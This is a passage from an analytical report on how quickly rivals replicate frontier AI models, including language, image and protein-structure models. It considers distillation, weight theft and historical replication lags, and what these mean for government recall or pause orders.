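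Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, though not tenfold. If the saving is fivefold, a rival that would otherwise need 30 times the computing it has would need only six times as much. With training costs falling tenfold a year, its wait would drop from just under 18 months to just over nine, so preventing all distillation would delay it by about eight months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because some estimates of how fast costs fall already include distillation, and this calculation may therefore count part of its effect twice.

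### The dispute over distillation's share

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024, with some requests sent through resellers that concealed who was asking. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that it greatly shortened the companies' development times.

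Earlier disclosures support the claim of large-scale distillation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. But not every detail of the advisory is reliable, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic released that model only in late September 2025. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this does not mean the government directed the activity, and reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

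China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The spokesperson disputes whether the practice is wrong more than whether it happened. According to the Reuters review, Chinese officials had said in talks in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitment.

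Sources disagree on how much distillation contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distillation is a useful shortcut to early reasoning ability but far from the primary driver of Chinese progress, and that losing it wouldn't severely hamper the laboratories.

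The amount of text extracted was probably enough to matter. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens can suffice to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the amount doesn't show how much distillation helps companies keep up, because a company may extract a lot of text because it is cheap, even if it could have managed without it. Measuring the effect would require knowing how much later the same models would have appeared without distillation, and no such comparison exists. Epoch AI estimates a several-fold saving, which is too large for distillation to be a minor convenience but too small to explain how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power keep up.

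Distillation may also become harder for the companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improves. The three agencies advise providers to watch for suspicious patterns of use and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

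### Theft and leaks

A rival who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy of the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and a developer has to protect all of them.

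The main obstacle to stealing a model is the developer's security, and outsiders have little basis for estimating how long it will hold. A state that stole a model would have strong reasons to hide the theft, so it could have the capability months before anyone noticed. A government might then order a recall and wrongly believe it had delayed the most dangerous actor, which already had the model.

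A secret theft of model weights ends the lag only for the thief, but a public leak ends it for anyone with the hardware to run the model. Thieves may take methods instead of weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stolen methods save a rival research time, but the rival still needs the chips and months of training.

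### Which routes an order closes

A recall stops rivals from collecting more of the withdrawn model's answers, but it closes no other route to the same capability. Someone could still steal the weights, and rivals keep their staff, their chips and whatever they have learned about how the model works. A deletion order prevents later theft of the weights if it reaches every copy, which is hard to prove. A pause that begins before training leaves rivals nothing new to distill or steal, but they can still make their own discoveries, and training costs can still fall.

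Rivals keep the answers they have already collected from a model, and after it goes offline they can still train new models on those answers or pass them to others. The three agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which it published in July 2026, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the US order took it offline, and it returned on July 1. If the allegation is right, Moonshot must have gathered the data in those three days or in the few weeks between Fable 5's return and K3's publication, unless it had access before the launch. In any of these cases, a recall could have kept the data out of K3 only if it had come almost immediately and stayed in force.

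Rivals can also switch to another teacher. Other closed models stay available during a recall, and strong open-weight models can do much of the same work. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to rely more on open-weight models, which would remove the need for access to Claude or GPT. The eight months in the earlier example applied to a rival that lost every teacher. Losing one of several good teachers would delay it much less, unless the withdrawn model was far ahead of the others in the dangerous skill.

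Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that delaying or restricting models like Mythos and Fable would set back mostly independent laboratories, and only temporarily. Large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. If one of those companies is the closest follower, ending distillation may slow the others without delaying the first substitute. Ending distillation causes a longer delay if the closest follower is a small laboratory that depends on the withdrawn model and hasn't yet collected the data it needs.

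## Language models from GPT-2 to o1

Between 2019 and 2025, other developers matched four of OpenAI's language models. A comparable model could be downloaded about six months after GPT-2, 23 months after GPT-3, 16 months after GPT-4 and four months after o1. Each figure depends on what counts as comparable and the date from which the lag is measured. A stricter test adds several months to the last three figures.

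### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could write coherent passages of a page or more, though it often needed a few attempts. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) said the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the size. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but thought that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

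The company then released a larger version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5. By Commey's count, the full release came 264 days after the announcement.

In late May, three and a half months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model that they had trained in about two months to write news articles. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans, so Grover was an adequate substitute for GPT-2 in producing fake news, one of the dangers OpenAI had named. The team didn't post its largest version online but sent it to researchers who asked. According to Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, vetted them by searching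 for their names on Google.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a replica of the full model. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of personal spending and a large amount of free computing from Google. Leahy planned to publish the weights on July 1 but decided against it after talking to other researchers. By then, tests had shown that the replica was much weaker than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, as 109 on one test, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. The replica had the same number of weights as GPT-2, and Leahy used at least as much hardware, but small differences in training made it worse. Dating the replication of GPT-2 from Leahy's announcement would therefore place it about two months too early.

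Two master's students at Brown University succeeded in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and they published the weights. The students had no experience with language models. Training took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided. They adapted code that the Grover team had published, so that team made the replication easier even though it had held back its own largest model. The students also published their training data, a reconstruction of the dataset OpenAI had kept private. In 2023 people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

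Other replicas never became public. In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet released a full-size model. OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), says the company was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got. Researchers usually keep results private until they publish a paper, so even OpenAI, which was asking, could not date the first replication.

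### Whether withholding GPT-2 helped

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Some of this delay occurred because Leahy, the Grover team and the company Hugging Face all had models that they chose not to publish. The lag could have been shorter if any group with a good replica had published it sooner.

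OpenAI's own August release of the 774-million-weight version may also have ended most of the delay for anyone who wanted to write believable fake news. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave that version's text a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model, which OpenAI withheld for another three months. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

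OpenAI and its partners used the time to study how extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums where people organize disinformation. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but it had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical skill. They found no working attempts, though they warned that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe.

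The delay probably didn't prevent much harm, since people who already had a nearly equivalent model did little with it. Defenders learned something about detection, but the danger they were preparing for had not yet arrived.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written a day after the announcement, described academic reaction as largely negative, with critics saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. A professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it within a month or two. This estimate was about right for the work itself, since the Grover project took roughly two months, but it took longer for somebody to start, succeed and decide to publish.

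Zellers had a different objection, telling Shevlane that withholding the model was the biggest danger because researchers couldn't develop defenses against something they couldn't study. OpenAI partly met this objection by giving four research institutions access to the model, but each agreement took extensive negotiation.

The best argument for the staged release is that it was practice. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the field had to change its publishing habits before models became dangerous, or it would not be ready in time. Jack Clark, who worked on the release, was more critical in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), recalling "some very confident claims about AI safety". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark comparing AI risk to financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison also notes that training a model of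 GPT-2's class cost around $20 by then, though that price applies to the smallest version.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and offered it through a hosted service. The most detailed account of how others caught up is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, in which Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models. He collected dates, computing, costs and team sizes from papers and conversations with researchers, and estimated any missing figures. He counted a model as a replica only if it had the same design as GPT-3, was trained from scratch and scored within 2% of GPT-3 on the same tests.

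DeepMind was the first to build a better model than GPT-3. It had trained Gopher by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication, but didn't reveal the model until it published a paper a year later. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published that paper nine months sooner and that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner. Gopher's lag was 11 months if counted from that earlier date for GPT-3. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

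DeepMind did not offer Gopher to customers. The Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a comparable model mainly for Korean, in May 2021. In August, the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened a service based on Jurassic-1, an English-language model the size of GPT-3. For a customer who had lost access to GPT-3, the closed-rival lag was more than 14 months, twice the lag calculated from Gopher's training date.

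Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. Cottier estimates that its final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimated totals were $6 million for OPT-175B and $49 million for GPT-3. Much of the saving came from better chips. These estimates are rough. Cottier's range for GPT-3's final run is $5 million to $33 million, and Pilz and colleagues give a figure just below that range, $4.6 million.

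OPT-175B only just qualified as a replica of GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests, which put it at a limit that Cottier describes as somewhat arbitrary. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable overall. Meta also gave the weights only to approved researchers, perhaps hundreds to thousands of people, so the model was not fully open-weight.

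The open-weight lag was much longer than 23 months if the downloadable model had to be uncontroversially better than GPT-3. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download such a model, although China's GLM-130B came close. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, 33 months after GPT-3, and reported that even a version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta again restricted access to researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week.

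### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, but it had finished training the model 218 days earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. OpenAI therefore had the capability for seven months before rivals could try it.

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and opened it to subscribers in February 2024. Google reported a score of 90% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%. But that score used 32 tries at each question, and under the standard method Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored 86.8% under the standard method. The closed-rival lag was therefore 11 months if Gemini Ultra counts as the first model to match GPT-4, or 12 months if Claude 3 Opus does.

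Llama 3.1 405B is usually considered the first open-weight model comparable to GPT-4. Meta published it in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release and almost two years after GPT-4 finished training. In Meta's own tests, it performed on par with GPT-4. Meta trained it on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so students could not have done this replication.

SemiAnalysis rates Llama lower. On its combined score from four tests, Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that OpenAI also released in March 2023. It finds that DeepSeek V3 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o, in December 2024. GPT-4o was a later version that OpenAI built to be cheaper and faster, and SemiAnalysis doesn't consider it much more capable than GPT-4. If that is right, the open-weight lag for GPT-4 could have been as long as 21 months.

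### o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on September 12, 2024. SemiAnalysis notes that by the middle of that year, every major laboratory was already publishing research on improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer.

DeepSeek released the first comparable closed model, a preview of R1, on its chat site in November, ten weeks after o1-preview. It reported scores at o1-preview's level on two math tests. About a week later, Alibaba published the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, which beat o1-preview on competition math in Alibaba's own tests but trailed it on graduate-level science. The open-weight lag for competition math was therefore two and a half months.

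DeepSeek published R1's weights on January 20, 2025. *How far behind are open models* puts R1's lag behind o1-preview at 4.3 months because R1 reached several of the scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. SemiAnalysis puts the lag at 8.5 months because R1 began 12 points behind on the firm's combined score and closed the gap only with an update in May 2025. The two results are compatible, since a model can match another on some benchmarks and still be weaker on average.

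DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Neither figure includes earlier research.

### Comparing the lags

| Original model | First comparable closed rival | First comparable open-weight model | Cost or computing of the open-weight model | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Grover, May 2019 (3.5 months) | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 (6 months) | About $50,000 | Similar perplexity on most datasets |
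| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, trained by December 2020 (7 months), public a year later | OPT-175B, May 2022 (23 months), for approved researchers | $1.7 million for the final run, $6 million in all | About 2% less accurate over 14 tests; later doubted |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, February 2024 (11 months), or Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (12 months) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16 months) | More than 16,000 H100 chips | Developers' own test scores |
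| o1-preview, September 2024 | Preview of DeepSeek R1, November 2024 (2.3 months) | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 (4.3 months) | $294,000, plus about $6 million for the base model | Several of the same test scores |

*Lags run from the original's announcement.*

In all four cases, a rival had a comparable closed model before anyone could download one. This is partly true by definition, because a developer has a model before publishing its weights. The time between the two is more informative. It was 16 months for GPT-3 but only two for o1, where the same company produced both the closed model and the downloadable one. If a government expects the first substitute to be a foreign rival's closed service, it may have very little time before downloadable weights follow.

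Secret replications make announcement dates an unreliable measure of replication lag. An official who considered withdrawing GPT-3 in early 2021 would have found no announced rival of comparable ability, although DeepMind already had one, Gopher. If the official was worried about misuse by customers, Gopher didn't matter as long as DeepMind kept it private. But withdrawing GPT-3 would have given DeepMind a commercial reason to offer Gopher sooner, and DeepMind could have ended the delay at any time by doing so.

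The open-weight lags shorten from GPT-3 onward, but they don't decline steadily across all four models, because GPT-2's was only six months. GPT-2 was cheap enough for two students to copy with donated computing, but GPT-3 was not. SemiAnalysis also finds that open-weight models have caught up about twice as fast in each new period. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. The four-month lag for o1 may therefore be a low point and too short an estimate for later models.

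These cases can't establish the typical lag, because they all involve famous models from one company and people study them because somebody eventually caught up. The table leaves out failed attempts such as EleutherAI's effort to match GPT-3, which ended with a much weaker model trained with about a sixth of the computation. Commey similarly warns that five well-known releases illustrate differences in timing but can't show how common those differences are. Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights and the day a particular actor can run it.

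The cases also do not measure what happens after a recall. GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 stayed on sale while rivals caught up, so competitors could study the models' answers and customers had less need for a substitute. Except for the work on Grover's propaganda, the comparisons use general tests of language, knowledge and reasoning rather than tests of the specific tasks a government might fear.

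## Image generators and protein models

Image generators and models of protein structure cost far less to train than leading language models, and much of their training data is free to download. Rivals have usually produced a rough substitute within three to eight months, but a downloadable model that does the whole job as well as the original has often taken more than a year. An order can therefore delay a danger much longer if it requires the best model than if a passable one is enough.

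### DALL-E

OpenAI announced DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021. It works much like a language model. One network compresses each picture into a sequence of codes, and a second learns to continue a caption with the codes of a matching picture. According to *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the second network had 12 billion weights and trained on 250 million captioned images. OpenAI published the method and the compression network but did not release the second network.

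A Chinese team described a similar model, CogView, in May. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) calls the two projects concurrent and reports that CogView had a third as many weights as OpenAI's model and about an eighth as many training images. If the team had already started when OpenAI announced its model, the work took longer than the gap of four to five months.

In July 2021 volunteers published DALL-E mini, a much smaller model that anyone could download. They built it from parts that other researchers had already released. *RenAIssance* (2023) names BART, a language model, and VQGAN, which compresses images. DALL-E mini was only a rough substitute for DALL-E, because its pictures were crude and faces were often smeared. By August 2022 at the latest, 19 months after DALL-E was announced, people could download a clearly better model than DALL-E.

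### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on April 6, 2022, and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. The model used diffusion, a method in which developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the caption.

Google described its own diffusion model, Imagen, in May. In Google's tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and offensive material in the training data.

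Neither company's caution kept the capability from the public for long. In August the start-up Stability AI gave a third model, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). It released the weights publicly on August 22, four and a half months after DALL-E 2 was announced and three months after Imagen was. OpenAI kept its waiting list until late September, so many people could download Stable Diffusion before they could use DALL-E 2.

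Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on 256 Nvidia A100s, which would have cost roughly $600,000 at cloud prices. The training images came from LAION, a German non-profit that had published links to billions of captioned images on the web.

The lag was short mainly because much of the research came before DALL-E 2. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits earlier work on "latent diffusion" by researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway, who had posted it in December 2021. Their network removes noise from a compressed version of the picture instead of from every pixel, which takes much less computing. Even if DALL-E 2 had been subject to an order on launch day, these rivals would have had a finished method and only the final model left to train. Keeping DALL-E 2's method secret would have made little difference to them.

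Most recent home computers could run Stable Diffusion, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), though they needed a powerful enough graphics card (Willison, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022). The lag for an individual user therefore ended almost as soon as the files were released. By contrast, a large open-weight language model such as Kimi K3 needs dozens of linked chips.

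ETCentric described Stable Diffusion as similar in capability to DALL-E 2, but without the filters that blocked pictures of public figures. Its results were not yet fully convincing, but for somebody who wanted fake pictures of a politician, a weaker model without filters was still more useful than a better one that blocked them. Once the weights were public, nobody could recall them, as later attempts to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed.

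Full parity with DALL-E 2 is harder to date because Stable Diffusion was worse at some kinds of prompt and better at others. Stability AI's larger SDXL, released in July 2023, is a safer marker of parity, which puts the lag at under 16 months. Imagen's case is clearer because researchers at Stability AI copied its published design. Their DeepFloyd IF appeared in April 2023, 11 months after Imagen. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, it scored 6.66, compared with Imagen's 7.27.

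### The image generator in GPT-4o

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, and a month later it began selling the feature to developers as GPT Image 1. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) evaluated the feature in April using three tests. One was GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects in the right colors, numbers and positions.

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image on August 4. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the model scores higher on GenEval than GPT Image 1 does at its high-quality setting. The lag on this test was therefore at most a little over four months, and shorter if another open-weight model passed GPT Image 1's score earlier.

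*ImagenWorld* (2026), a broader test, produced a different result. It had a language model grade pictures from zero to one, and GPT-4o averaged 0.93 to Qwen-Image's 0.87. They scored 0.95 and 0.93 on how good the pictures looked, but 0.89 and 0.79 on how well the pictures matched their instructions. An official worried about attractive but misleading pictures might consider Qwen-Image an adequate substitute, while one worried about forged documents, in which every detail has to be right, would have more reason to think the replication lag had not ended.

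By October 2026, *GenOlympiad* (2026) was testing three OpenAI successors to GPT Image 1. The open-weight models in its comparison had up to 20 billion weights, and each could run on a single A100 chip.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months. Every two years, research groups compete in a contest called CASP to predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. On November 30, 2020, the organizers announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had come close to experimental accuracy for most proteins in the fourteenth round.

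DeepMind outlined its approach at the conference but did not publish its method at first. Working from the outline, a team at the University of Washington picked out five ideas and tried many ways to combine them. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, RoseTTAFold, which the team published with its weights on July 15, 2021. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but clearly beat every other entry.

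The team gave limited hardware as one possible reason. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained the network on fragments totaling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days to make a single prediction. RoseTTAFold could make one in about ten minutes on a gaming card, after spending about an hour and a half searching for related proteins.

RoseTTAFold was still not as good as AlphaFold 2, but it was good enough for some work. Its predictions, unlike those of the laboratory's previous program, were accurate enough to solve protein structures from four sets of X-ray data that had defeated earlier attempts. Crystallographers therefore had an adequate substitute for that task seven and a half months after the contest.

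DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method, code and weights on the same day, which ended the lag for anyone who only wanted predictions. Researchers who wanted to retrain or change the model still lacked the training code and data, as *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes.

OpenFold, a reproduction of AlphaFold 2 that anyone could train, supplied these in June 2022, 19 months after the contest. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenFold with AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein sections from the next CASP round. OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on 45 of the 90 sections.

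The team also found that a model of this kind can reach as much as 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time. This helps explain why a rough substitute can appear so much sooner than a model that fully matches the original. Even a group with little computing power can reach most of the accuracy.

Most of OpenFold's raw data was public, but turning it into training material required a lot of computation. AlphaFold 2 compares each protein with related proteins from other species, and finding and aligning these can take several hours for one protein. The alignments that Ahdritz and colleagues published took more than four million hours of computing to produce.

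The OpenFold team also took a shortcut that resembles distillation. Part of the training set consisted of predicted structures for about 270,000 proteins, which the team generated with AlphaFold 2's weights because training an initial model from scratch would have cost too much. If DeepMind had not released the weights, OpenFold would probably have arrived later.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the method in *Nature* in May 2024, but Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which developed the model, released no code and offered only a restricted web service. After researchers protested, Google DeepMind released the code in November and gave academics access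 to the weights for non-commercial work.

By then other developers had published substitutes. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the US start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Researchers at MIT published Boltz-1 in November, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published Protenix in January 2025. *AI-enabled protein design facilitates future plant research and crop breeding* says these four tools replicate most of AlphaFold 3's functions.

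AlphaFold 3's functions were easier to replicate than its accuracy. According to SBGrid's *FoldBench* page, this benchmark compares all five models on 1,505 targets that differ from their training data. One of its hardest tasks is predicting where an antibody attaches to its target. AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 47.9% of these cases, well ahead of the others, according to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* collected 100 predictions for each complex from AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, and AlphaFold 3 generally did best on all three types of immune complex tested. Even Boltz-2, which the MIT team released in 2025, was slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3, according to *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*.

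ByteDance reported full parity with AlphaFold 3 in February 2026, 21 months after that model's publication. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), the company said Protenix-v1 was the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests while matching its training data cutoff, approximate size and computing per prediction. Both companies and academics may use Protenix-v1.

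It was reasonable to wait for an outside check because, according to Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, many models whose developers had claimed to match AlphaFold 3 did worse when others tested them. Tamarind, which sells access to such models, then ran three newer ones and found large gains. For example, ByteDance's next version, Protenix-v2, succeeded in 67.1% of cases on FoldBench's antibody task. But Tamarind compared this with the 47.9% that others had published for AlphaFold 3, instead of running both models itself.

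In *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues (2026) did run AlphaFold 3 and Protenix-v2 under the same conditions, on 200 antibody complexes, and found a smaller lead for Protenix-v2. It succeeded in 60.5% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 53.5%. OpenDDE, an open model from Aureka AI Research, reached 64.0%. ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026) released in May, was about level with AlphaFold 3 at 54.0%. Protenix-v2 dates from April 2026, so on independent evidence, full parity on this task came 23 months after AlphaFold 3.

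Even then, the best model depended on the task. Ramon and colleagues also altered antibodies at their binding sites and paired others with the wrong targets. OpenDDE often still assigned high confidence to these false matches, while Protenix-v2 was better at rejecting them. A laboratory screening thousands of candidates might therefore prefer Protenix-v2 despite its lower score.

### A closed successor

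Isomorphic Labs announced a more accurate system, IsoDDE, on February 10, 2026, and kept the model and its method private. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in a test with drug-like molecules, and made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions for antibodies.

In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda suspected that private industry data might have helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that such data was essential, because Corso's team was still making large gains with public data.

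Five months later, OpenDDE's developers said their model had reached IsoDDE's level. The evidence is strongest for antibodies, but Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, could compare their model only with IsoDDE's published results, and their chart of accuracy against training effort still shows a gap. They do not claim to match IsoDDE on drug-like molecules, having found that success with antibodies is a poor predictor of success with drugs. OpenDDE can therefore replace, at best, part of what IsoDDE does.

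### Rough substitutes and full parity

| Original | Rough substitute | Full parity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, January 2021 | DALL-E mini, July 2021 (6 months) | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 (19 months at most) |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 (4.5 months) | SDXL, July 2023 (under 16 months) |
| Imagen, May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 (3 months) | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 (11 months) |
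| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Qwen-Image, August 2025 (4 months) | Not shown; Qwen-Image trails on a broader test |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (7.5 months) | OpenFold, June 2022 (19 months); original weights public after 7.5 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 (4 months) | Protenix-v1, February 2026 (21 months), or Protenix-v2, April 2026 (23 months) |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026 (5 months), for antibodies | Not shown |

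*Lags run from the original's announcement to a model people could download. Parity dates for DALL-E and DALL-E 2 are judgments, since no single test settles them.*

Where both dates exist, full parity took roughly two and a half to six times as long as a rough substitute. Suppose a government had withdrawn a model like AlphaFold 3 for one year from launch day, and rivals had kept to the same timetable. The order would have gained four months if a rough substitute was enough for the dangerous task, or the whole year if the task required full parity. If the rough substitute could do 70% of the dangerous work, the order would have gained the equivalent of 6.4 months.

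Which of these applies depends on the hazard, which the table doesn't measure. A rough substitute was enough to make abusive fake pictures. The answer is less clear for biology, because the accuracy scores here measure how well models predict structures, and predicting a structure is several steps away from making anything harmful.

### What a regulator could change

Many organizations could afford to train these models. OpenFold was trained on 44 A100 chips and Stable Diffusion on 256. OpenDDE used 400 A100s for six weeks and a smaller set of newer chips for a week. Its 414,000 chip-hours would have cost about $1.7 million at the hourly price implied by Stable Diffusion's figures. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, needed more than 16,000 newer chips.

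Rules aimed at large training runs therefore do not cover most of these models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 training operations. Even if OpenDDE's chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have performed about a twentieth of that. Regulators can set a lower threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports from developers who used more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, and a run of OpenDDE's size could have exceeded that. But a government only learns from such reports that a substitute is on its way, and a threshold that low would also cover much ordinary science.

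A government can do even less about data that is already public. All the models that Ramon and colleagues tested had learned from experimental structures available by the end of September 2021. Two of the open models, OpenDDE and Protenix-v2, outperformed AlphaFold 3 without newer structures, which supports Corso's view that developers could still get more out of public data. An order to delete AlphaFold 3's training set would have left nearly all of the same material in public archives.

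New data is easier to influence, especially when a public body pays for it. Drug companies have published few of their many structures of proteins bound to candidate drugs, but an open effort is publishing more. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports the release of 717 new structures of this type with an open model. Funders could restrict the small share of such data that worries them and leave the rest open, though this would not stop a foreign laboratory from publishing similar data.

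Publishing a method helped rivals follow, but they also managed it without a published method. Chai-1 took four months to follow AlphaFold 3, whose method was published. RoseTTAFold's developers had only a conference outline and took seven and a half months. OpenDDE's developers had almost no information about IsoDDE and took five months to come close to it on antibodies. These cases suggest that keeping a method secret adds months rather than years to the rough lag, but three cases can't separate the effect of secrecy from everything else that changed over those years, including the open code that OpenDDE's developers started from. Secrecy may matter more for IsoDDE's work on drug-like molecules, where Isomorphic might also have better data.

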